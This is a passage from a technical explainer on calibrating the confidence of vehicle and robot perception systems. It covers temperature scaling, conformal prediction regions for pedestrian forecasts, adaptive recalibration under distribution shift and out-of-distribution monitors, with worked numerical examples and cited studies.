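The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small when nearly all the cases in the group turn out the same way, so a system can lower it by separating safe cases from risky ones. In the table, miscalibration accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.155.

Suppose the system instead gave every detection a confidence of 77.5%, its average success rate. Its ECE would fall from 6 points to zero, but its Brier score would rise to 0.174. The confidence would also be useless for deciding when to stop, because it would be the same for a clear view of a pedestrian and for a smudge. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason not to rely on ECE alone.

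Accuracy is a separate measure, and both versions of the system are right 77.5% of the time. Halving every confidence in the table, to 30%, 40% and 47.5%, would ruin the calibration without changing the accuracy or the ranking of detections from riskiest to safest. A good ranking is enough for a monitor that stops the car for the riskiest 5% of detections, but a planner that weighs the probability of a collision against the disadvantages of braking also needs calibrated confidences.

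### When the average hides the fog

The car might make another 1,000 detections, all at 90% confidence, with 900 in clear air, where 92% are correct, and 100 in fog, where 72% are correct. That makes 828 + 72 = 900 correct detections, so calibration is perfect overall. The confidence is 2 points too low in clear air, which hardly matters, but 18 points too high in fog, where a planner that allows for 10 errors per 100 detections would get 28.

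The overall figure also depends on the weather during the test. If half the detections came from fog, 82% would be correct and the detector would be 8 points overconfident. If they all did, it would be 18 points overconfident. A distribution shift can therefore break calibration even if the detector performs as before in each kind of weather.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors used outside their training conditions, notes that miscalibration can vary by object class, object size and region of the image. A calibration test is only informative about groups, such as foggy scenes or small objects, that it examines separately and that have enough cases for a reliable estimate.

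### Temperature scaling

The usual fix for an overconfident network is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be the simplest of the methods it compared and often the most effective. A network computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities. Before this conversion, temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant *T*, which developers fit on labelled examples kept out of training. A *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The most likely class stays the most likely, so accuracy does not change.

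Suppose the detector gave all 1,000 detections a confidence of 95%, which corresponds to a raw score of 2.94. A *T* of 1.34 reduces the score to 2.20, or 90% confidence, which makes the average right. But the foggy and clear detections had the same raw score, so they still have the same confidence. Correcting the clear ones would take a *T* of about 1.2, and the foggy ones about 3.1. A single *T* fitted mostly on clear weather will be closer to the first value. A developer could fit both values with enough labelled images of fog and a reliable way for the car to recognise it.

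In a 2019 comparison, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on two collections of photographs and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error on slightly distorted images, but the error grew considerably as the distortion got stronger. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under strong distortion, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. In a separate test, networks trained on handwritten digits received images that weren't digits, and most methods still produced confident answers.

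### Detectors and trajectory predictors under shift

The finding about temperature scaling still holds for recent vehicle perception. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested two 3D object detectors on nuScenes, a public set of city driving recordings. One detector used six cameras and the other a laser scanner. The researchers fitted each correction on 40% of the validation recordings and tested it on the rest, first as recorded and then with simulated snow, fog, darkness, missing laser points and other disturbances at three severities. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, averaged over ten object classes.

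| Correction, fitted per class | Camera, as recorded | Camera, disturbed | Laser, as recorded | Laser, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Isotonic regression replaces the single constant used in temperature scaling with a rising curve fitted to the data. It did much better, but its error was more than twice as large on disturbed data as on undisturbed data for the camera, and almost four times as large for the laser. Intervals were also less well calibrated on disturbed data. After temperature scaling, the miscalibration area for object positions rose from 1.7 to 3.8 points for the camera and from 1.5 to 5.3 for the laser.

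The last row is the researchers' own method, which adjusts the confidence according to how close a detection's features lie to those of correctly detected training objects, much like the feature-density methods described earlier. This should help with fog, since two detections with the same raw score can then receive different confidences. But the average gain over isotonic regression was small, and in simulated fog the adjustment raised the error slightly, from 5.9 to 6.9 points for the camera and from 6.4 to 7.0 for the laser. It was more useful for positions measured by laser in fog, where it cut the miscalibration area from 5.2 to 3.2 points. The extra step took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, or 0.6 with a simpler density model that performed nearly as well.

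Even on undisturbed recordings, six networks combined were slightly worse calibrated here than one uncorrected network, with a calibration error of 9.1 points for the camera and 16.0 for the laser. A detector outputs many boxes per scene, so the software must first work out which boxes from different networks refer to the same object, and in crowded streets it often merged neighbouring objects. Ovadia and colleagues got good results from ensembles on tasks with one answer per input, which don't require this step.

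Testing a predictor in a new city is a popular way to check robustness that doesn't always change the errors. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with a simple predictor that assumes vehicles keep their current velocity. The error that one prediction in ten exceeded was nearly the same in Boston and Singapore (23.9 versus 23.7 metres), because this predictor's errors depend on how vehicles move, not on what the city looks like. The researchers therefore added a harder test, calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns.

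A camera detector depends on what the city looks like. When Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated theirs on Boston and tested it in Singapore, the calibration error was 8.5 points with temperature scaling, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with the familiarity adjustment. The adjustment helped here, although it had increased the camera's error in simulated fog. Learned trajectory predictors may also benefit from estimates that account for familiarity. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined a relative of SNGP with traffic rules in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*. They report substantially better calibration than earlier predictors on nuScenes, including in tests with little training data and tests across cities.

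### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that maps camera images and a spoken or written instruction to robot movements. Many of these models choose each part of a movement from a numbered list and assign a probability to every option on it. A movement might have seven parts, covering the hand's position, its rotation and the gripper. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen options before the robot moved, then tested whether this average matched the rate at which the robot completed the task.

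Four models were tested on LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. Each suite had ten tasks with 50 random starting arrangements per task, for a total of 500 trials. Including compressed versions of one model, there were 22 combinations of model and suite, and the table shows four of them. Its last column gives *p*(1 − *p*), the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the success rate *p*.

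| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 4.6 points | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 8.8 points | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 16.2 points | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 38.1 points | 0.398 | 0.249 |

The first and last rows show the best and worst ECE of the 22. UniVLA on the Spatial suite had the highest success rate but was poorly calibrated. It failed in only 2.8% of trials, so most of its 16-point gap must come from confidence that was too low, which would lead a robot like this to call for help when it didn't need any.

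The constant forecast has the better Brier score in all four rows and in the other 18 combinations. Before the first movement, then, the robot's overall success rate on a suite was a better forecast than its own uncorrected confidence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the exact success rate is known only after the trials, but a developer could estimate it from earlier trials.

Correcting the confidence scores helps to some extent. Zollo and Zemel had a language model reword each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the robot's confidence over the versions. This cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 24% to 40% on three suites, but changed the other three models' ECE by only a few percent. They also found that the ECE of one part of a movement could be twice that of another. Fitting a separate correction to each part, using 20% of the trials, lowered the error by up to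 almost 20% compared with the best-known single correction. All these trials were in simulation, on tasks similar to those the models had trained on, so calibration may well be worse on a physical robot in an unfamiliar setting.

### Confidence in a movement and confidence in the task

The probability that a network assigns to its next movement differs from the probability that the whole task will succeed. If a task takes 50 movements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and any mistake makes the task fail, the robot succeeds only about 60% of the time. Real robots can often correct a mistake, so the true figure may be higher, but the 99% alone is not enough to calculate it.

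A robot's confidence in an action can also be lower than its chance of completing the task. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the first action settles the outcome and the robot then picks at random between two harmless actions. Its 50% confidence in the second action is perfectly calibrated for that action, but the task always succeeds. Similarly, if the people who recorded the demonstrations opened and closed the gripper at random while the robot arm was moving with nothing in its hand, the network could have low confidence in its gripper commands during those movements without any effect on the task. Calibrating for task success therefore requires trials labelled by how the task ended.

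Checking calibration also requires choosing when to read the confidence. Reading it before the first movement leaves the most time to prevent an accident, but later readings draw on more evidence. Zollo and Zemel measured calibration at 100 points through each trial, for two versions of OpenVLA on three task suites. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. Their explanation for the late decline is that a robot that has already failed beyond recovery may still assign a high probability to its next movement.

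They illustrate the use of later readings with a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. They imagine a monitor that would stop the robot if it was close to an object and its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one trial, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. In another, confidence fell sharply before the robot touched the bottle, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. The rule would also have interrupted a third trial that succeeded. It measures progress as a share of the trial's total length, which isn't known while the robot is running, so a usable version would need to estimate progress from the robot's observations so far.

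A direct estimate of task success should fall when something goes wrong. In an example from *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the predicted probability of success rises when a robot lifts a bowl, falls when the bowl sits unsteadily on the plate, and stays low when it tips over. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train such an estimate by moving the confidence at each step towards the confidence at the next, and the confidence at the last step towards the actual outcome. If confidence is 0.8 just before the bowl wobbles and 0.3 just after, training lowers the 0.8. On simulated tasks kept out of training, this method gave better Brier scores at each stage than training every step directly on the final outcome. It worked even when the only inputs were the movement probabilities, which suggests that these contain information about success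 once a developer has calibrated them against actual outcomes.

Some newer robot models generate a continuous path instead of assigning probabilities to a list of options. For these models, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the successful demonstrations contained a state like the current one. It gives every recorded moment a random string of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict the string from the robot's internal features. The network's average squared output is larger for states that occurred less often. If a state occurred once, the network can reproduce its string, so the average squared output is 1. If a state occurred 100 times with different strings, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero, so the average squared output is about 0.01.

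The small network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp and a bad sign after a lift. A simple curve fitted to a small set of labelled successes and failures converts the result to a probability. In simulation, handing control to an expert when this probability was low raised the success rate compared with never intervening. The method relies on familiar states leading to success, so it could miss a failure that looks like an ordinary demonstration.

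Developers can also train the robot model itself on task outcomes, so that its movement probabilities reflect those outcomes. *CalVLA* (2026) did this and separated failures from successes better than several versions without the training, but not clearly better than a simple linear formula applied to the unchanged model. The average success rate fell, which a developer would miss by checking only the quality of the confidence estimates.

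## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction can correct a network's intervals when a calibration test reveals that they are too narrow. It uses held-out examples to size prediction sets so that they reach a chosen coverage, and it works with any predictor. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents a version that takes only a few lines of code.

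### The procedure with 19 examples

Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and an engineer wants to draw a circle around each prediction that contains the pedestrian's actual position 90% of the time. The engineer takes recordings of 19 pedestrians that the network did not see in training and scores each one by the distance between the predicted and actual positions.

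The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank

(*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where *n* is the number of examples and α is the accepted error rate. Here the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest errors are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.6 metres, the 18th smallest is 0.9 metres. From then on, the software draws a circle with a radius of 0.9 metres around every prediction.

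Guaranteeing an error rate of 10% requires at least 9 examples, and 1% requires at least 99. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and the only valid region is infinite.

For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the threshold comes out at 0.75, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.25. The dark shape at dusk, rated 70% pedestrian and 30% post, keeps both labels, while a shape rated 95% and 5% keeps only one. (A robot can treat candidate plans in the same way and ask a person when several remain.)

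A fixed radius does not account for some predictions being harder than others. If the network also outputs a standard deviation, the engineer can divide each error by it before sorting. With a threshold of 2, a standard deviation of 0.3 metres then gives a radius of 0.6 metres, and a standard deviation of 1 metre gives a radius of 2 metres. If the network's standard deviations are all too small by the same factor, the threshold rises by that factor to compensate.

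### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the new pedestrian's score and the 19 calibration scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. If it is, it doesn't exceed the 18th smallest calibration score. The circle therefore has a 90% chance of containing the pedestrian.

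The argument uses only ranks, so it holds however bad the network is, and the errors needn't follow a bell curve. A bad network results in a larger circle. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even scores of random noise would give valid sets, though useless ones.

### A lucky or unlucky calibration set

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new pedestrians. An engineer usually has one calibration set, and the radius it produces may be too small for every later drive. With 19 examples, true coverage is below 80% if at least 18 of them happened to come from the easiest 80% of cases. The probability of this is

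19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. The general result, given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is that coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution if there are no ties. Here it is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. With 499 examples the standard deviation is 1.3 points. Coverage then has about a 7% chance of being below 88%, compared with 32% for 19 examples, and almost no chance of being below 80%.

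The engineer can also ask for 95% certainty that this particular calibration set gives at least 90% coverage. With 29 examples, setting the radius to the largest error is enough, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a guarantee of this kind because developers typically have one dataset for all future predictions. This guarantee requires either more data or a larger radius.

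### Rare and difficult situations

Coverage is also an average over situations, so, like the detector's calibration, it can be right overall but far too low in fog. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simplest sets tend to cover easy groups too often and hard groups too rarely. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) reports that, in a marble labyrinth, a method with smaller regions missed the 90% target for some of the marble's contact states.

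The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight-second forecasts on the nuPlan driving benchmark. Its method also models how errors at successive times depend on each other. The table shows the results for a 10% error rate. The last column gives the part of the forecast that the researchers considered usable, based on a risk formula that uses the width of the region.

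| Scenario | Coverage | Average area of region | Usable forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 1.0 s |
| Roundabout | 92.8% | 118 m² | 1.5 s |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 0.5 s |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 0.7 s |

A circle of 691 square metres has a radius of almost 15 metres, which would fill many intersections. Accepting a 20% error rate cuts the area there to 303 square metres and extends the usable forecast to 1.1 seconds, or 3.9 seconds in normal driving. These coverage figures are also somewhat generous, because the predictor outputs several possible paths for each vehicle and Shu and colleagues count a success if the region around any one of them contains the true path. A planner has to avoid all of these regions because it can't identify the correct one in advance.

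Calibrating each group separately, like fitting a separate temperature for fog, requires enough examples of each group and a reliable way to recognise it. Examples are hardest to get for rare groups, where separate calibration is most needed. The guaranteed error rate is still an average within each group, so calibrating on intersections doesn't guarantee that rate at an unusual intersection.

### Planning around moving pedestrians

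In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) showed how a planner can use these regions, and a lot of later work builds on their design. Their planner uses model predictive control. In each cycle, it computes a series of steering and acceleration commands, carries out the first, and plans again from new observations. The distance between every planned position and the position the network predicts for each pedestrian must be at least a safe distance plus the conformal radius. With a safe distance of 0.5 metres and a radius of 0.9 metres, the car stays at least 1.4 metres from the predicted position. If the prediction is wrong by no more than 0.9 metres, the real gap is at least 0.5 metres.

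A drive involves many predictions, and the chance of at least one miss grows with their number. If each of 20 steps had an independent 10% chance of a miss, 88% of drives would have at least one. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the accepted error rate by the number of steps. An error rate of 5% over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, and guaranteeing that rate requires at least 399 calibration trajectories. They had 2,000, so the radius at each step was the fifth-largest calibration error at that step.

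Dividing the error rate is safe however the errors are related, but it is often too cautious, because a pedestrian who is hard to predict at one step is usually hard to predict at the next. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside all their regions, or 99.6% instead of the intended 95%. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), about a robot that balances on a ball, likewise notes that extending a guarantee for each step to the whole forecast requires larger radii.

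Lindemann and colleagues also simulated a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians, and the car violated the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. They had made two practical changes that their proof doesn't cover. They used the smallest radius found at any point in the drive for each look-ahead time, and they let the planner relax the safety constraint when no plan could satisfy it. The runs are therefore evidence that the approach works in a simulator, but weaker evidence that the theorem holds for this car.

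Instead of dividing the error rate, one can give each recorded trajectory a single score, its largest error at any time. A 90% region then covers the whole path in 90% of cases. This also prevents the common mistake of treating successive images of one pedestrian as separate calibration examples. These images are nearly identical, so a hundred of them carry far less information than recordings of a hundred people.

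The drawbacks of whole-trajectory calibration are that a long recording counts as only one example and that the radius has to fit the worst moment. If errors are typically 0.3 metres after one second and 3 metres after five, the five-second error almost always sets the radius, which is then far too large for predictions one second ahead. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) reduces this problem by dividing each error by a scale chosen in advance for that object and time. Its guarantee applies only at the chosen times, so a pedestrian could leave the region between them.

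### Adaptive conformal inference

The proof fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. Snow or a festival crowd could make pedestrians harder to predict than they were in the recordings. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses a conformal threshold to detect failures, lists hardware wear, sensor drift and operator behaviour among the changes that prevent its guarantee from strictly holding in use.

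Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the region as errors arrive. The software keeps a working error rate, which starts at α and changes after every prediction:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the rate from 0.1 to 0.0955, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Five misses in a row lower the rate from 0.1 to 0.0775, and the software then uses the calibration data to size its regions for 92.25% coverage. If the rate drops below zero, the region becomes infinite and is certain to contain the next true value.

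This rule gives a guarantee without exchangeability. However the data change, the share of misses over *T* predictions differs from α by at most (0.9 + γ) / (γ*T*), which is 181/*T* with these settings. In the worst case, the share takes 18,100 predictions to come within one percentage point of α, or half an hour at ten predictions per second. In tests on share-price volatility, the method stayed close to 90% coverage through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed calibration failed.

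A good average over half an hour isn't enough for a car, because it can include two seconds of very bad predictions. With a step size of 0.005, the software could miss 23 times in a row before its region became infinite. With a step size of 0.05, the region would become infinite after three misses in a row, but the working rate would then be −0.035. Because each hit adds only 0.005, the region would stay infinite for at least seven predictions. Feedback also arrives late, since the software can't check a forecast for two seconds ahead until two seconds have passed.

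### When the robot changes what it meets

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's driving doesn't affect how pedestrians move. They consider this roughly true of a car that drives cautiously, but a conformal planner can violate the assumption. When the radius changes, the car drives differently, pedestrians respond, and the calibration data no longer describe how they move. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that a threshold is valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data.

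Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, using a predictor that ignored this reaction. When they calibrated only once, coverage fell to nearly zero. When they recalibrated after every policy change but made no allowance for the next one, coverage was also close to zero in the early rounds but recovered later. The stated 90% was therefore no guide to the actual coverage, although a miss did not necessarily mean a collision, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

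Their solution starts with a radius that is known to be safe and adds an allowance each time the policy changes. The allowance depends on κ, an upper limit on how many metres the prediction error can change when the radius changes by one metre. If the latest trials call for a radius *q* that is smaller than the current radius *r*, the next radius is

(*q* + κ*r*) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation of quadcopters (small drones with four rotors), *r* started at 8 metres, the first trials gave a *q* of about 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 4.8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after a few more rounds it was close to 1 metre. In the pedestrian simulation, the radius settled near 0.78 metres and coverage held at its 90% target. The methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54 metres, which made their paths more efficient but left most pedestrian trajectories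 outside the region.

This protection needs a lot of data and a reliable value for κ. Each update took 1,000 trial runs in the pedestrian study and 200 in the quadcopter study. If κ is too low, the guarantee fails, and nobody knows its true value for real pedestrians. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover the quadcopter study, although the radius did settle there. The quadcopter study also wasn't a hard test, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and even the simpler methods had no collisions.

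Binny and Dixit instead recalibrate repeatedly without an allowance until the radius stops changing. If changing the radius by one metre changes the next one by half a metre, the differences halve each time and the process settles. If it changes the next one by 1.2 metres, the differences may keep growing. In simulations with two or three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. However, its guarantee applies only after the process settles, so a developer would want to run the early rounds in a simulator or with very cautious vehicles.

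Another approach is to reweight the old calibration data to match what the new policy is likely to encounter, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does. This avoids collecting a complete new dataset, but it can't help with situations that the old policy never produced. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that reweighting guarantees coverage averaged over calibration sets, while adaptive methods control only the long-run share of misses.

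### Why a valid region can freeze the robot

The coverage guarantee doesn't limit the size of the prediction regions, which must grow if the predictor is poor, the forecast is long or the accepted error rate is low. Large regions may force the robot to take long detours, or to stop because no path avoids them all.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in a simulated area of 10 by 10 metres. The robot had a radius of 0.35 metres and each pedestrian a radius of 0.25, so their centres had to stay at least 0.6 metres apart. Adding a conformal radius of 1.4 metres would block a circle with a radius of 2 metres around each pedestrian. Eight such circles have a combined area of about 100 square metres, the same as the whole test area. Circles that overlapped or extended past the edge would leave gaps, but the robot would have few routes through them.

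With eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, a planner that used adaptive conformal regions as hard constraints did not reach its goal within the time limit in any of ten trials, and took 102 seconds on average. CoCoNav succeeded in nine of ten, had no collisions and took 39 seconds. Guo and colleagues also compared calibration methods in a crowd moving in all directions. With the standard adaptive method, which repeatedly produced infinite regions, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. With two methods whose regions stayed finite, it succeeded in every trial. The robot was faster with these two methods but may have been less safe, since it had collisions in two of ten trials, compared with one for the standard method, although ten trials are too few to tell.

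CoCoNav avoids freezing by separating planning from checking. The planner treats the regions as penalties, so it always has a path to propose. A second step checks this path against the regions. If the path fails, the robot tries a list of prepared manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, it brakes and records that it had no certified action.

Over a long run, the share of moments when the robot is too close to someone is at most the accepted error rate, plus a term that shrinks with time, plus the share of moments when the robot missed a pedestrian or had no certified action. This last share leaves a gap in the guarantee because it has no fixed limit and could be large in a dense crowd. The calculation is fast enough for a small robot. On a four-legged robot with an Nvidia Xavier NX computer, the planner ran 50 times a second, five times as often as the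 perception software that supplied pedestrian positions.

Smaller regions would prevent many of these problems, and conformal regions aren't always larger than the alternatives. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compared them with a model based on the safety standard ISO 13855, under which a person near a robot arm may move at 2 metres per second in any direction. The median volume of the conformal regions was 7.6 times smaller. They also met the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, unlike regions from a standard Gaussian formula. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) presents a method that learns a score that adapts to each scene, which also makes the sets smaller. The method runs on an onboard computer that uses less than 30 watts.

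## Detecting unfamiliar situations and falling back

Conformal guarantees no longer hold when new cases differ from the calibration data, and a network's confidence often doesn't reflect the change. Many systems therefore include a runtime monitor, which checks the system as it runs and flags conditions in which people should not trust it. Some monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the model's training data. Others look for mistakes in the model's output or signs that the task is about to fail.

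### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and coming failures

An unfamiliar input, a wrong output and a failed task can each occur without the other two. A city bus covered in a photograph of a forest may look like nothing in a car's training data, but the car may still label it a bus and pass it safely. In an ordinary scene on a clear afternoon, perception software may merge a pedestrian with the lamp post she is leaning on, but if she stays on the pavement, the trip ends normally. A delivery drone may receive only familiar images and estimate everything correctly, including the position of its landing pad to the centimetre, but have too little battery left after a headwind to reach the pad.

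A detector of unusual inputs would flag the bus but miss the other two cases. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues flew a drone that had to land on a red box among scattered objects. A keyboard that was new to the scene set off the detector, although it lay on the ground and did not affect the landing. The researchers also describe the reverse problem, in which an aircraft locates its landing pad with high confidence on top of a burning building.

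### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors measure distance in feature space. The system stores the features of ordinary observations and compares each new observation with the most similar ones. Suppose it has stored the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors. Both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) are closest to the second stored vector, with similarities of 0.96 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the system flags only (0, 1). Density methods, described earlier, replace the nearest neighbours with a fitted distribution.

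Sinha and colleagues applied this to descriptions of scenes. An object detector listed the objects the camera recorded, and a small language model turned the list into a vector. The variety of objects in the stored experience mattered more than the number of recordings.

Other detectors use reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. If it is trained on ordinary streets, it rebuilds them well and strange scenes badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy signals an unfamiliar input. The forest on the bus would also produce a large difference. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) object to both reconstruction and similarity methods because a scene can differ from the training data without causing a failure.

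A system with several sensors can compare their readings, much as a filter tests a new reading against its prediction. Suppose a camera puts an obstacle at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and radar puts it at 25 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The 15-metre gap is 4.7 times its expected standard deviation, so at least one estimate is almost certainly wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it misses errors that both sensors share. Some software also checks the condition of a single sensor, as Tesla's degradation detection does for cameras (covered in a later section).

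A monitor can compare successive plans from a robot that plans several movements at a time. The robot might plan 16 movements, carry out 8 and plan again, so that two plans cover the same 8 movements. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next on the right, the robot may hit it. But many policies choose at random among good options, so two plans can differ harmlessly. STAC, a method from Agia and colleagues, therefore draws a batch of plans each time and measures the distance between successive batches. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that most successful runs stayed below.

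A robot that puts a cup in the wrong place without moving erratically can pass the STAC test. To catch such failures, Agia and colleagues give a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and the model assesses whether the robot is making progress. One such model took 14 seconds on average to respond. That delay is acceptable when a robot has stalled at a table, while STAC handles erratic movements, which need a quick response. Together, the two checks form a monitor called Sentinel.

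Sinha and colleagues use a slow language model to decide whether an anomaly matters. A fast check, which took about 53 milliseconds on a drone's onboard computer, starts the language model only when it finds something unusual. In a test with written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 reasoned step by step and called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without that reasoning, it called for a fallback in 65% and 6%, respectively. The reasoning took 19 seconds on average over a network connection, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second would travel about 280 metres. Newer models may answer sooner, but even if the delay is only a few seconds, the car needs a plan for what to do while it waits.

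### Why no detector works for everything

The difficulty is partly mathematical. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no detector trained only on familiar examples can approach the best possible performance for every kind of novel input, however many examples it is given.

Novel inputs are hard to detect partly because some look the same as familiar ones. Suppose half of all novel objects and a fifth of familiar ones produce the same blurred image at dusk. The detector must either accept that image as familiar or reject it. If 10% of inputs are novel, accepting it causes errors in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases and rejecting it in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, so accepting is better. If 80% are novel, the errors are 40% and 4%, so rejecting is better. The training data contain no novel inputs, so they can't be used to estimate how common novel inputs will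 be.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can remain impossible even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap and the number of training examples has no fixed limit. Any finite set of examples is consistent with too many accounts of what is normal. For example, if a system's recordings show pedestrians and cyclists but no scooter riders, scooter riders could be new, or they could be ordinary and just happen to be missing from the recordings.

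Extra assumptions can make the task possible. If every novel input lies more than a known distance from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms disappear as the examples fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a bounded size, then for any desired error rate, some fixed number of examples is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a limit on how abruptly the density of inputs can change also works when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap.

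Another assumption is that the familiar region is convex, so that any point between two familiar points is familiar too. In two or more dimensions this isn't enough by itself, but it is enough when the familiar inputs also have a continuous density. Even then, no fixed number of examples suffices for every case.

Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the system measures distance. The kangaroo described earlier, which the network gave features like a pedestrian's, violates the gap assumption in that network's feature space but might satisfy it in another. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite problem in a driving simulator, where ordinary scenes could look unfamiliar. With features from an image model called CLIP, their detector caught 86% of anomalies and flagged 5% of ordinary scenes. When the stored experience came only from routes that never passed an anomaly, the detector caught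 99% of anomalies but flagged 57% of ordinary scenes, because the streets looked new. A detector that used lists of objects instead was unaffected by how the streets looked.

The impossibility results apply to guarantees that a detector will work on every kind of novelty, so they don't rule out good performance on particular kinds. Fang and colleagues conclude that detectors can recognize images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data, but that developers shouldn't expect one method to work everywhere. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), finds similar limits for detectors that only rank inputs from most to least familiar. A developer therefore has to state which kinds of novelty a detector covers and test it on those.

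### Operating conditions in an automated parking system

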